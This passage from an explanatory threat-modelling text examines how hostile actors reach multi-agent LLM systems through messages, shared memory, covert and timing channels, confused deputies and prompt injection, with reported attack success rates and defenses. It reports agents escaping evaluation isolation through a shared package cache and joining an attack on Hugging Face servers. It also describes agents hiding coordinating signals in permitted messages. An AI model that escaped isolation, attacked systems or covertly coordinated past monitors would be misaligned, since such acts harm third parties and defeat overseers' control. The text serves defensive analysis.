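Removing the originally compromised agent may therefore not end the threat, because its children can carry the same instruction. New agents can also undermine guarantees that depend on the share of faulty members. One classical guarantee for group decisions holds only if that share is below a third. Two hostile agents out of seven meet this condition, but if one of them creates a child that follows the same instruction, three out of eight are hostile and the guarantee no longer applies, even though no new attacker has arrived. Yang and colleagues conclude that a claim about the tolerable share of malicious agents is incomplete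 unless it specifies who can join, who counts as a member and how new agents gain trust.

Counting agents is also unreliable when one person controls many of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 people behind them. If a system gives each agent a vote, an attacker can gain influence by registering more agents (a Sybil attack). *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) proposes tracing agents to a common controller before treating them as independent. The method relies on authenticated declarations of who controls what, so it can't uncover two companies secretly cooperating.

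An analyst can list the kinds of agent that may appear, and the rules for creating them, before any of those agents exist. Suppose the shop let its supervisor create a temporary agent for each disputed refund. The list would need one entry for these agents, stating who can create them, what memory and permissions they start with, who can end them and what they leave behind. If they start with the supervisor's full memory, a false rule about kettles could reach every new dispute.

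Each temporary agent would also need its own identity. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report that most current deployments reuse a person's or service's credentials for their agents. If the shop did the same, its records might show that the supervisor's account had approved a refund, but not which of several temporary agents had used that account.

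## Through which channels can one part of the system affect another?

After listing the actors, the analyst looks for channels, meaning every route by which one part of the system can affect or learn about another. A hostile actor can do harm only through a channel it can reach. Messages between agents are the easiest channels to find because the configuration usually specifies them. Others are things few people think of as communication, such as a vote, a log file or the time of a download.

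### Drawing the messages as a graph

A directed graph consists of nodes joined by arrows, called edges. An analyst can represent a system's message channels this way by making each agent a node and adding an edge from agent u to agent v if u can send messages to v. Li and colleagues write this graph as G = (V, E), where V is the set of agents and E is the set of edges.

Two agents that can message each other need two edges, one for each direction, because the threats differ. A false instruction from the shop's supervisor can make the transaction agent pay out money. If the transaction agent falsely reports that a payment failed, the supervisor may order the payment again.

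The number of edges depends on the topology:

| Topology | Edges with n agents | Edges with five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, in which each agent passes its work to the next | n − 1 | 4 |
| One-way ring | n | 5 |
| Hub | 2(n − 1) | 8 |
| Full mesh | n(n − 1) | 20 |

The five-agent figures describe the systems that Li and colleagues tested. The formula for the full mesh is n(n − 1) because each of the n agents can send messages to the other n − 1. With twenty agents, a hub has 38 channels and a full mesh has 380, so an analyst working by hand can still cover the hub but will struggle with the mesh.

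Systems with the same number of edges can differ in how far an agent's influence reaches. A five-agent chain in which agents can also reply to the one before them has eight edges, the same as the hub. Text can get from any agent to any other in at most two steps in the hub but can take four in the chain, and an agent may drop or reword it at each extra step. In a one-way chain, the last agent can't affect the others by message.

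Real products can have more links between agents than their basic design suggests. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, describes a hub-like design in which subagents return their results to the main agent. Subagents that the main agent named when it created them can also message one another.

### What the message graph leaves out

The agents can bypass the supervisor through the shop's case record, which the message graph doesn't show. All five agents can read and write the record, so it adds 5 × 4 = 20 one-way routes, as many as in a full mesh. The analyst can show these routes by drawing the record as its own node, with an edge from everyone who can write to it and an edge to everyone who can read it.

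Yang and colleagues identify six interfaces at which information, decisions or permissions cross from one part of a system to another. They make a useful checklist for finding the missing edges:

| Interface | What crosses it | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Users, new agents, documents and data entering the system | Supplier's product notes |
| Message transfer | Text sent from one agent to another | The eight message channels |
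| State propagation | Information that one agent stores and another uses later | Shared case record |
| Authority transfer and action | Delegated permissions, and the actions that use them | Refund interface |
| Collective commitment | Several agents' outputs becoming one decision | Supervisor's decision, based on the others' reports |
| Detection and intervention | Monitoring, blocking, undoing | Staff operator's corrections |

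The kettle threat passes through four of the six channels. It passes through admission when the product notes enter the system, message transfer when the policy agent sends its report, collective commitment when the supervisor gives approval, and authority transfer and action when the payment is made.

Admission also includes the descriptions of tools. An agent decides which tool to call by reading a short description of each, so whoever writes a description can influence the agent before it uses the tool. The agent also reads the tool's output, which someone else may have written, as when a search tool returns strangers' web pages.

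In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for attack routes by defining every type of action in a model of an agent system and considering how an attacker could exploit each. They found five: a user's query, a tool's result, retrieved content, a message from another agent, and a tool call by an untrusted third-party agent. This is a good way to avoid relying on memory, but it finds only attacks that use actions included in the model. Ji and colleagues assume that tools come from a trusted source, so the list excludes malicious tool descriptions. It also doesn't include votes.

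Agents can exchange messages through tool calls. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes systems in which a manager agent calls its workers as if they were tools. The manager puts its instruction in the call's arguments, and the worker's reply comes back as the result. A security monitor that scans only the chat logs would miss both the instruction and the reply.

Copying a credential can open a new channel while the system is running. If the transaction agent copied its password for the refund interface into the case record, anyone who can read the record could send refunds, even though the configuration would still give access to only one agent. *AgenticOS*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), proposes an operating system for agents in which a separate gateway would hold passwords and keys. An agent could ask the gateway to perform an action that its task allows, but would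 never hold a credential it could copy.

Agents that never message each other can still affect one another through group decisions. Suppose three of the shop's agents voted on large refunds. If two disagreed, the third agent's vote would decide, so that agent could cause a payment without sending the transaction agent anything. The analyst can draw the vote as a node too, with an edge from each voter and an edge to the agent that acts on the result.

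When an agent asks for human approval, its request influences a person, and the person's answer releases or stops the action. Zhao and colleagues build approval into the system's interface and record who confirmed what. The record helps an investigator afterwards, but it doesn't make the request accurate. If the supervisor asked the staff operator to approve a refund without mentioning that the return was late, the operator might approve it even though the full file would have ruled it out.

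The logs and monitors that operators install to observe a system are also channels. A log can carry customers' addresses to everyone who reads it, and a monitor that can block messages can interrupt the work. The analyst should find out who or what uses a monitor's output. In one version of an experiment in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), a language model rated every step the agents took. The agents never saw the ratings, so the monitor could affect them only by slowing them down or by prompting a human operator to stop the run.

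El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, measured how much a check of final answers alone would miss. They gave agents private records, such as medical files, and looked for details the task didn't require. In systems with several agents, such details appeared in 27.2% of final answers, 46.7% of shared memories and 68.8% of messages between agents. In about 42% of runs, they appeared in the messages or the memory but not in the final answer.

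El Yagoubi and colleagues count an unneeded detail as a leak even if only another agent saw it, so these percentages show how widely data spread inside the system, not how often an outsider obtained it. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o, are also well behind current ones. Even so, an analyst who listed only the customer chat as a disclosure route would have missed most of the places the data went. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) similarly recommends looking for leaks in everything an observer can see, including tool-call arguments, and not only where a system stores data.

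### Declared channels and used channels

A configuration declares which channels exist, but a run may use only some of them. Li and colleagues distinguish the declared graph from the activated graph, which contains only the edges whose messages some agent took in before the system produced its result. They need the activated graph because they rank channels by importance, and an idle channel could get a misleading score.

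A list of threats should include the idle channels, because an attacker has no reason to keep to the shop's test cases. Suppose the shop tests its agents on a hundred returns, all well within the deadline, and the supervisor never consults the policy agent. The activated graph would have no edge between them, and an analyst who relied on it would miss the kettle threat.

Small changes to agents' instructions can also bring an idle channel into use. Abrahamsson and colleagues gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a store for notes. Two agents each held half of the information needed for a joint answer, but no prompt mentioned other agents or said that the store was shared. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, agents read one another's notes in all 50 runs when they were told to "check your workspace again before submitting", but in only 1 of 50 runs without that instruction. A second researcher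 independently rebuilt the experiment and got the same two figures.

Whether agents use a channel also depends on the model. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, gave groups of five agents a message board without telling them to use it. The average number of posts per run ranged from zero for GPT-6 Luna to about 35 for GPT-6 Astra. If the shop tested its system with one model and then switched to another, its record of which channels the agents use could be out of date.

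Execution logs can also omit information needed for the list. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) notes that agent frameworks log in different formats and may not record the topology, so the analyst may have to infer it. According to *GRADE* (2026), an ordinary trace records the steps an agent took but not what each step relied on. The shop's log might show that the supervisor received two reports and then approved a refund, but not which report it relied on. Program code can be a better starting point. *AgentFlow* (2026) uses an agent program's code to build a graph of possible dependencies, including those that a particular run never uses.

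Agents can still find channels that the code and configuration don't show. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's evaluation environments, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, noticed traces of other agents in a shared cache of software packages. They turned part of the cache into a message board by creating directories whose names other agents could read. Abrahamsson and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

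The arithmetic experiment shows that a shared store can carry information between agents who don't know it connects them. Both agents who needed the joint answer got it right in 49 of 50 runs in the original version and 47 of 50 in the rebuilt one. When each agent had a private store, with everything else the same, they never did. The tasks made the discovery easier by supplying the labels under which the agents saved their results. The experiment doesn't show that the agents meant to communicate, since an agent may just have used a number it found. This matters little for a threat list, because a false number could have reached the other agent by the same route.

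Eichhorn and colleagues tested a setup closer to the July incident. They removed the message board but left a shared folder that the instructions didn't mention. The folder contained a note from a fictitious agent asking for data, and frontier agents replied through the folder. The note makes this weaker evidence that agents start such exchanges unprompted, but planting one resembles what an attacker would do.

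Analysts can check how a system isolates its runs and look for such routes before any agent finds them. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examined the default settings of software that runs many agent tests in parallel. With one common setup, a small service started in one test environment was readable from another, even though the two shared no files. In a second setup, separate attempts at a task shared a workspace, so one could overwrite another's files. A third gave every trial its own copy of the data.

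The list should include every channel that the system makes possible, even those that don't appear in test runs. It helps to mark each one as declared, observed in a run, or merely possible, since some channels deserve more protection than others and a given actor may be able to use only a few.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The package cache held files that agents could read, but information can also travel through things that don't normally hold data. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a program that someone else owns. The program must be prevented from passing the data to its owner, and Lampson named this task the confinement problem. A leak is harder to notice than a wrong answer, because the customer usually gets no sign that data has escaped.

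The program could save the data in a file for its owner or send the owner a message. More subtly, it could encode information in its bill, since the owner must receive a copy. It could also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program detects the machine slowing down and speeding up.

Lampson worked out one example in detail, using a rule that stops two programs from having the same file open at once. The confined program opens the file to send a 1 and leaves it closed to send a 0. The owner's program then tries to open the file and learns from success or failure which bit was sent. A second file signals that a bit is ready, and a third signals that the receiver has taken it. The programs can transmit any text this way, one bit at a time, without writing anything in the files.

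Lampson applied the word "covert" only to channels that nobody intended to carry information, such as the load on the machine, and classed the file trick as a misuse of storage. Later writers usually call both kinds covert channels. Lampson noted that a program which never called any other program would be confined, but considered the rule impractical. That rule would be even less practical for agents, which are used mainly to call tools and one another.

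### A shared resource matrix for the shop

Ten years later, analysts still found such channels mostly by ad hoc methods. In *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983), Kemmerer proposed a table that makes the search more systematic. Each row is an attribute of something that more than one party can use, such as a file's contents or whether the file is locked. Each column is an operation. The analyst writes M where the operation can modify the attribute and R where it can reference the attribute, meaning the attribute's value affects what the operation does or returns. A possible channel exists wherever one party can change an attribute that another can observe.

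Suppose the shop's product-notes feed lets the supplier see when someone last fetched the notes on each product. Suppose also that the policy agent fetches the notes on a product only when a case concerns it. Part of the shop's matrix would then be:

| | Supplier publishes notes | Policy agent fetches notes | Supplier checks time of last fetch | Agent writes to case record | Agent reads case record |
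|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text of the notes** | M | R | indirect R | | |
| **Time of last fetch** | | M | R | | |
| **Text of the case record** | | R | indirect R | M | R |

The shop already knows about the channels in the top and bottom rows. The supplier can affect the policy agent through the notes, and the agents can affect one another through the case record. The channel in the middle row is new. The policy agent changes the time of the last fetch, which the supplier can see, so information can flow from the shop to the supplier through a feed that was supposed to carry it only the other way.

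The entries marked "indirect R" come from a step Kemmerer calls the transitive closure. The supplier's check references the time of the last fetch. The policy agent's fetch set that time, and the fetch depended on the case record. The check therefore indirectly references the case record, so the analyst adds an R there. The analyst repeats this until no new entries appear. When the policy agent looks up the rules, the supplier learns that someone is probably asking to return a kettle. This discloses something about the shop's customers even if every agent is honest.

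A compromised policy agent could use the same channel on purpose. Kemmerer sets four conditions for a storage channel, in which the sender changes something that the receiver later inspects. Both must have access to the same attribute, the sender must be able to change it, the receiver must be able to detect the change, and they must have some way to start and stay synchronized. The analyst can use the matrix to check the first three conditions, but has to imagine how the fourth could be met. Here, the sender and receiver could agree that a fetch within a given hour means 1 and no fetch means 0.

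Kemmerer also recommends estimating how fast a channel is before deciding whether to block it, add noise to it or ignore it. At one bit an hour, the policy agent would need 17 hours to send a five-digit number. That is too slow to steal a customer database but fast enough to leak a door code. The shop could close this channel by having an ordinary scheduled program fetch all the notes every night and keep a copy for the policy agent. The fetch time would then not depend on any case.

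Timing channels need a different test. The sender varies how long the receiver waits, and the receiver measures the delay with a clock. The shop's agents all use the same provider's model, so heavy use by one agent might slow the replies to another. Kemmerer ignores channels between parties that may already communicate directly, which would remove this channel from the shop's matrix. The channel would matter if the provider served the shop and a competitor from the same machines.

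The method raises an analyst's confidence but can't guarantee that the matrix is complete. Kemmerer advises building the matrix from the plain-language description first and repeating the exercise with the finished code, because a description leaves out details that can carry information. The free space in a shared memory is one such detail. If an agent sees an error when the memory is full, another agent can signal it by filling the memory. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting agents' memory, therefore requires the system to discard untrusted entries silently when space runs out. It doesn't cover timing channels.

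### Information hidden in permitted messages

Agents can also hide information in messages they are allowed to send. Zhao and colleagues point out that an agent often has several acceptable ways to phrase a summary or order a list, and that its choice among them can carry a signal. The length of a message can also carry a signal, as can the decision whether to send one. Checking each message for forbidden content would not reveal these signals.

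Yang and colleagues cite studies in which agents coordinated covertly through messages that followed all the rules. This especially undermines votes, because two agents that appear to agree independently may have coordinated their answers. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite research that found models from 2024 had a limited ability to hide information, though more capable models were better at it. Those models are now old, so the finding is a poor guide to what current models can do.

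Fixed message formats, standard lengths and regular sending times all leave less room for a hidden signal. Zhao and colleagues propose such measures but accept that they can't eliminate covert channels completely. The measures also limit how freely agents can write, which is part of what makes agents useful. For example, the shop could restrict the policy agent's answers to the supervisor to "allowed" or "not allowed" and a rule number, but the agent then couldn't explain an unusual case.

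Encryption does not solve the problem either, because it hides the content of a message but not the fact that someone sent it. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) describes how network observers can see which agents contact each other, when, how often and with how much data, and may be able to infer from this what the system is about to do. An observer of the shop's network might learn to recognise the burst of traffic that precedes a refund.

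Little is known about how serious such channels are in practice. Yang and colleagues found only limited controlled evidence in the literature on leaks between agents through timing, input and output, or network traffic. Few measurements show how much an observer could learn this way, so the shop's analyst should list timing and traffic as possible channels and record their capacity as unknown.

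## How does an analyst decide which actors can carry out a given threat?

An actor can carry out a threat if it has, or can get, the access needed to cause the outcome. The analyst first checks the actor's own permissions, then works out what the actor could do through other parts of the system.

### The direct test

Each outcome needs a different kind of access. For the shop's case record, the test gives these results:

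| Outcome | Access needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Read | Five agents, staff operator |
| Modification | Write | Five agents, staff operator |
| Interruption | Block, or flood with so much data that others can't get through | Staff operator; any agent, if nothing limits how much it can write |
| Loss | Delete, or overwrite the only copy | Staff operator; any agent, if new entries can replace old ones |

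The model provider is missing because nobody gave it permission to read the record, but its computers process a copy whenever an agent reads the record. Bishop and Snyder distinguished these two ways of getting information in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (1979). In a *de jure* transfer, a user acquires the right to read something. A check of permissions alone misses *de facto* transfers, in which the user acquires the information itself, usually as a copy and with someone's help, and may never have the right to read the original.

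### Adding indirect reach

To find what actors can do through others, the analyst can follow a short algorithm:

1. For each actor and component, write down what it can read, write to, block and delete.
2. Choose a threat and note the access that its outcome needs.
3. If an actor can write to something that a component reads and acts on, add the component's write, block and delete access to the actor's own.
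4. If a component can write to something that an actor reads, add the component's read access to the actor's own, since the component may pass on what it has read.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, using the added access too, until a complete pass adds nothing.
6. List every actor that now has the access noted in step 2.

The procedure always ends, because each pass only adds access and there is a limited amount to add.

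Suppose the threat is that the supplier causes a refund the rules don't allow, which needs write access to the refund interface. With only the policy agent, the supervisor and the transaction agent, and without the case record, the passes go as follows:

| Pass | Write access the supplier gains | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Product notes | The supplier publishes them |
| 1 | Policy agent's messages to the supervisor | The policy agent reads the notes |
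| 2 | Supervisor's messages to both other agents | The supervisor reads the policy agent's messages |
| 3 | Refund interface, and the transaction agent's messages to the supervisor | The transaction agent reads the supervisor's messages |
| 4 | None | |

The supplier therefore belongs on the list. If the analyst puts the case record back, the supplier gains the refund interface in the second pass, because the record bypasses the supervisor. Making the supervisor more careful would leave that shorter route open.

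The result is different for disclosure. No agent writes to anything the supplier reads, so step 4 adds nothing and the supplier can't obtain a customer's address. (If the notes feed shows when someone last fetched the notes, the supplier can learn a little from that.) The supplier could still cause disclosure to someone else. In the full system, it gains write access to the chat through the customer-facing agent, which might then tell one customer where another lives.

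### What the answer depends on

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* calls what the direct test measures "permission" and what the indirect test measures "authority". In its example, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob doesn't. If Alice sends Bob copies, he has authority to read the file but not permission. Bob's authority depends on Alice's behaviour as well as on the permissions, and an analyst can't generally predict behaviour.

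The analyst can still calculate a limit on what an actor can do. If the analyst assumes that every program might do anything its permissions allow, the answer to "can this actor carry out the threat?" is either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". Accounting for the known behaviour of some programs can turn a "maybe" into a "no". *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and these limits.

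In the algorithm, the decision depends on how the analyst interprets "acts on" in step 3. If the analyst assumes that the policy agent might do anything after reading the notes, the supplier can cause a late refund. If the refund interface itself calculated each deadline from the order date and refused late refunds, nothing the supplier wrote could cause one. An analyst can rely on that calculation after reading and testing the code, but has no comparable way to establish what a language model will do with every possible text.

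The analyst also has to decide what access an actor might gain. A thief starts with no access to the shop but gains all of the operator's access by stealing the password. Permissions can also change, and for some sets of rules no general procedure can determine whether an actor will ever gain a given permission. Each entry should therefore state its assumptions, for example "the supplier, if the policy agent may follow any text in the notes".

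### An attacker who controls the network

Security researchers often assume what they call a Dolev–Yao attacker. *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) studies whether two people can exchange a secret message while an attacker controls the network between them. The attacker can obtain any message, stop it and send another in its place. The attacker is also a legitimate user, who can start conversations and receive messages, but can't break the encryption or tamper with the public directory of encryption keys.

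In one of their examples, Alice encrypts a message so that only Bob can read it. Bob confirms receipt by encrypting the same message for the apparent sender and sending it back. The attacker intercepts Alice's message and forwards it to Bob under the attacker's own name. Bob decrypts it, encrypts it for the attacker and returns it. The attacker can now read the message without having broken any encryption. The exchange becomes secure if Alice and Bob each put their own name inside the encrypted text, but adding another layer of encryption to that version makes it insecure again.

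Dolev and Yao test a protocol by looking for any sequence of the attacker's own operations and honest users' replies that removes all the encryption. The indirect test similarly counts what honest parties do in response to an attacker's input. Dolev and Yao take the worst case, so a protocol fails even if the attack works only when Alice happens to start another conversation.

If the shop properly encrypts and authenticates its messages, a Dolev–Yao attacker on its network can't read or alter them but can still block them, so interruption stays on the list. These measures don't restrict the supplier, whose notes arrive through a channel the shop set up for them.

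### A genuine message can be false

Authentication shows who sent a message. *A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1989) sets out what else a recipient needs before believing it. If the supervisor receives a report encrypted with a key that only it and the policy agent hold, it can conclude that the policy agent sent the report at some point. If the report includes a number that the supervisor has just issued, the supervisor can conclude that the report is recent. To conclude that the report is true, the supervisor must also assume that the policy agent has "jurisdiction", meaning it is an authority on the subject.

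The kettle threat passes all three steps. The policy agent did send the report, the report is recent, and the shop made the policy agent its authority on rules. The supervisor still forms a false belief because the supplier wrote the rule. Burrows and colleagues assume that principals believe what they say, and do not try to deal with untrustworthy ones. That assumption holds here, in the sense that the policy agent reports the rule it has accepted.

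Requests raise a different problem, since a request to pay £40 is neither true nor false. *Two Facets of Authentication* (Abadi, 1998) distinguishes holding a sender responsible for a message from giving the sender credit for producing it, and shows that some protocols support only one. An authenticated payment order gives the transaction agent grounds to hold the supervisor responsible, but it doesn't show that the supplier's text led to the order, or whether the shop's rules allow the payment.

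### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about a company that sold computer time. The company's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory to record usage statistics, and the company kept its billing file in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the file and the company lost its billing information.

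This user could not have destroyed the file under the direct test, but could have under the indirect test because the compiler acted on the file name.

The code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became unsafe when the company gave the compiler extra permission. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user and its own licence, because it had no way to specify which one it was using for each file. The company added a command for switching between them, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without access to the billing file could not name it as the output.

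The confused deputy problem is central for agents because nearly all of them use their own permissions while working on other people's text. The compiler received the file name separately from its own instructions, but a language model receives instructions and other text together. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C therefore calls these models "inherently confusable". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they can only make attacks on a language model less likely and less damaging.

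Capabilities would only partly help the shop. To do its job, the transaction agent needs a capability for the refund interface, and a false rule could still lead the agent to misuse it. David C recommends a stricter principle from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. The policy agent could then use the supplier's notes to describe a kettle, but not to tell the supervisor when customers may return one.

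### A formal model of privilege escalation

Ji and colleagues, whose five attack routes appeared earlier in the search for channels, also define exactly when an agent has done too much. In their model, users, agents, tools and databases exchange five kinds of event, such as a user's query or a tool's result. Each attack route corresponds to one kind of event. Each agent combines new events with its existing context, then produces further calls, messages and a reply. A round ends when no agent makes another call or sends another message.

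For a user's query *q*, let *T<sub>q</sub>* be the smallest set of calls and messages that would fulfil it. An agent commits privilege escalation if it makes any call or sends any message outside *T<sub>q</sub>*. The set includes the details of each call, so sending the correct refund to the wrong card would be an escalation.

Some defences control only the order of tool calls. One of them, CaMeL, plans the calls before any outside text can influence them. Ji and colleagues tested it in a simulated smart home, where the owner asked an agent to give a daughter access using an ID from a recent message. An attacker had put a different ID in the message. The agent called the right tools in the right order but used the planted ID, which gave the attacker access.

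The definition can't serve directly as a defence, because nobody knows *T<sub>q</sub>* in advance. SEAgent, the defence Ji and colleagues built, uses labels instead. For example, developers label each tool by its sensitivity and each agent by whether it comes from a verified source. As the system runs, SEAgent records the paths information takes and checks for forbidden ones before each tool call. In their example, a search agent from an unverified source has no access to a smart lock but asks the lock's agent to open the front door. SEAgent blocks the call because one of its rules forbids any path from an unverified agent to a sensitive tool, however many trusted agents lie between them.

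On AgentDojo, a set of tests for prompt injection, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack in a second set of tests. But Ji and colleagues found no large set of tests for confused deputies, so the evidence on those comes from the smart lock case. In single-agent tests of ordinary work, SEAgent wrongly blocked none of the tasks that used one or two tools and about 5% of those that used more. Ji and colleagues switched the rules off when they tested ordinary work with several agents, so we don't know how often SEAgent would interrupt legitimate cooperation.

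The shop could face that problem. A rule against any path from the product notes to the refund interface would stop the kettle threat, but it would also block every legitimate refund for which the policy agent had consulted the notes. SEAgent can ask a person to approve the call instead of blocking it, but the operator might then have to approve many harmless refunds.

### From a web page to a privileged tool

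Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested how far someone could get by controlling only a file or web page. They assumed that every agent was benign and that the attacker couldn't send the system a request. Each role in the basic attack contributes one permission:

| Role | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Author of the content | Write text that the system may read |
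| Reading agent | Open the content and report to the coordinator |
| Coordinator | Assign tasks to the other agents |
| Code-running agent | Run programs on the user's computer |

The author has no access to the computer. The reading agent can't run programs, but it includes the author's text in its report. The coordinator uses such reports to decide what to do next, and it gives the code-running agent a task that serves the author. Triedman and colleagues call this control-flow hijacking, because the attack changes which agent acts next. The indirect test finds this route in three passes, as it did for the supplier.

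They tested the attack on three widely used open-source frameworks. Malicious web pages got the systems to run harmful code 45–64% of the time, averaged across models, and every time with some combinations of model and coordinator. Older prompt injection methods almost never worked on the same systems. In some runs, the system carried out the harmful action another way after one agent had refused it, so testing each agent alone could give false reassurance.

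*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) describes an interruption caused from the same starting position. The attacker controlled only web pages and used them to make benign agents keep handing a task back and forth, so that the work never finished. The attack succeeded 80% of the time on average against teams of agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, but had no effect on a single agent with the same tools. A direct test would have missed this threat, because someone who controls only web pages cannot block or flood the system.

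### Injection in a six-agent system

To compare entry points, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) built a system for analysing financial documents. A coordinator worked with five agents that retrieved documents, ran calculations, analysed results, checked compliance and produced the output. The attacker could control the content the agents processed but not the agents themselves.

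They devised 14 kinds of attack and wrote 50 texts for each, revising those that failed in early rounds. An attack succeeded if the target agent did something outside its permitted role. They ran each kind on three models and reported the highest success rate:

| Where the attack takes effect | Kinds of attack | Success with protective instructions only | Success with four added defences |
|---|---|---|---|
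| User input | 3 | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool output | 4 | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 1.2% |
| Coordinator's decisions | 3 | 28% | 3.4% |

The four defences were signed messages with a record of their origin, filters between agents, tool access limited by role, and a monitor for unusual communication. Paul and Nandy report that together they cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. But their figures for the four groups average about 3.2%, so the 4.2% is either wrong or depends on a step they don't explain.

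Signing and origin records alone cut the success rate of attacks through messages from 31% to 2.8%. Paul and Nandy say this is because injected instructions can't forge a signature. But in one of these attacks, a compromised agent puts the instructions in its own output, which it would sign as usual. The origin records may have stopped such messages, but the experiment didn't test them separately from signing.

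The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The attack texts were also fixed before the final tests, and a persistent attacker who adapted to the new defences might do better. The study's list of entry points is more useful, because an analyst who considered only user input would have missed 11 of the 14 kinds of attack.

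### Threats that need several actors

Some threats require more than one actor. Ji and colleagues mention a known attack on Android phones in which two apps work together to steal a password. One can read the password but can't use the internet, and the other can use the internet but can't read the password.

The analyst can find such threats by pooling the access of two or more actors and running the algorithm as if they were one. The shop's nine principals form 36 pairs and 84 groups of three, which software can handle. The list needs only the smallest groups that can carry out each threat, since adding members doesn't take access away. Bishop (1996), in *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, worked out how many actors are necessary and sufficient to share information in one formal model of access. He also used the result to narrow down who could have taken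 part in a theft.

Actors may cooperate outside the system, where the analyst can't see a channel between them. The supplier can cause a wrong refund without help, but the money goes to the customer. If the two know each other, the customer can return an old kettle and share the refund with the supplier.

A rule that requires several approvals may also give less protection than it appears to. Suppose large refunds needed votes from two of the policy, database and supervisor agents. The policy agent can write to the case record, which the database agent reads, so the supplier might win both votes with one set of notes, without having to corrupt each agent separately. The analyst should therefore work out each actor's indirect reach before counting how many actors the threat requires.

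### Can every actor reach everything?

If agents may obey any text, the indirect test seems to list every actor for every threat. For wrong refunds in the shop, that result is correct. Only the transaction agent passes the direct test, but under the worst-case assumption all nine principals can reach the refund interface. The customer reaches it through the chat, the supplier through the notes, the operator and the provider through their influence on the agents, and the other four agents through the case record.

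Actors who influence the agents through text still can't gain access that none of the components has. If the refund interface pays only the card used for the order, and never more than the purchase price, nobody can use the agents to send money to a stranger. In the six-agent study, limiting each role's tools stopped every observed attempt to use a tool outside that role. With this defence alone, attacks through tool output still succeeded 34% of the time, so it did more to limit the damage attackers could do than to stop them from influencing the agents.

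Missing connections also limit what an actor can reach. In the systems that Miller and Shapiro describe, two parts with no connection between them can never gain one, because nothing can introduce them. The shop could have a separate agent answer questions using the product notes, and give that agent no route to the case record or to the agents that handle refunds. The supplier would then no longer be on the list of actors who can cause wrong refunds.

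If the shop needs the connection, it can track where each piece of information came from. Software in front of the refund interface could then reject any deadline that came from a supplier. This fails if the record of the source is lost when an agent rewrites the text. SEAgent avoids this by recording which components have been in contact, regardless of what the text says, but it also blocks some harmless actions.

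A model's own resistance is a weaker limit. In Malla and Siby's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the task-passing attack 92% of the time. The other three models never detected it without extra instructions, which cut the attack's success from 100% to 8% for one model but helped the others only modestly. Resistance makes a threat less likely, but it can disappear when the shop changes models, so the actor should stay on the list.

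It would also be a mistake to assume the worst of every component. Miller and Shapiro describe how researchers "proved" that certain systems couldn't enforce basic security policies, although programmers had already enforced them with small access-control programs. The researchers had assumed that all programs were hostile. The shop's analyst can avoid this error by assuming the worst of the five agents but counting on checks in ordinary software, such as the limit on refunds.

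## Are disclosure, modification, interruption and loss enough to describe what can go wrong?

Even when the analyst knows that the supplier can reach the refund interface, the entry still needs an outcome. The four outcomes used so far come from OCTAVE, which was designed with records and computer systems in mind. Groups of agents also vote, delegate and spend money, and some of what can go wrong when they do is hard to classify under those four outcomes.

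### What each outcome covers

| Outcome | What happens to the asset | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Someone learns something they have no authority to know | The customer-facing agent tells one customer where another lives |
| Modification | The asset changes without authorisation | The policy agent copies the supplier's false rule into the case record |
| Interruption | The asset still exists, but those who need it can't use it for a time | The supervisor and the policy agent keep handing a case back and forth, so refunds stop for an afternoon |
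| Loss | The asset no longer exists, or its owner no longer has it | An agent tidying the case record deletes the only photographs of a damaged kettle |

The four outcomes leave out the impact. In an example from *Conducting the Risk Analysis*, an insider alters a hospital's medical records. The outcome is modification, even if a patient dies as a result. Impact would be a poor way to sort threats because different outcomes can have the same impact. For example, the team at MedSite, OCTAVE's fictitious hospital, expected both disclosure and modification of patient data to damage the hospital's credibility.

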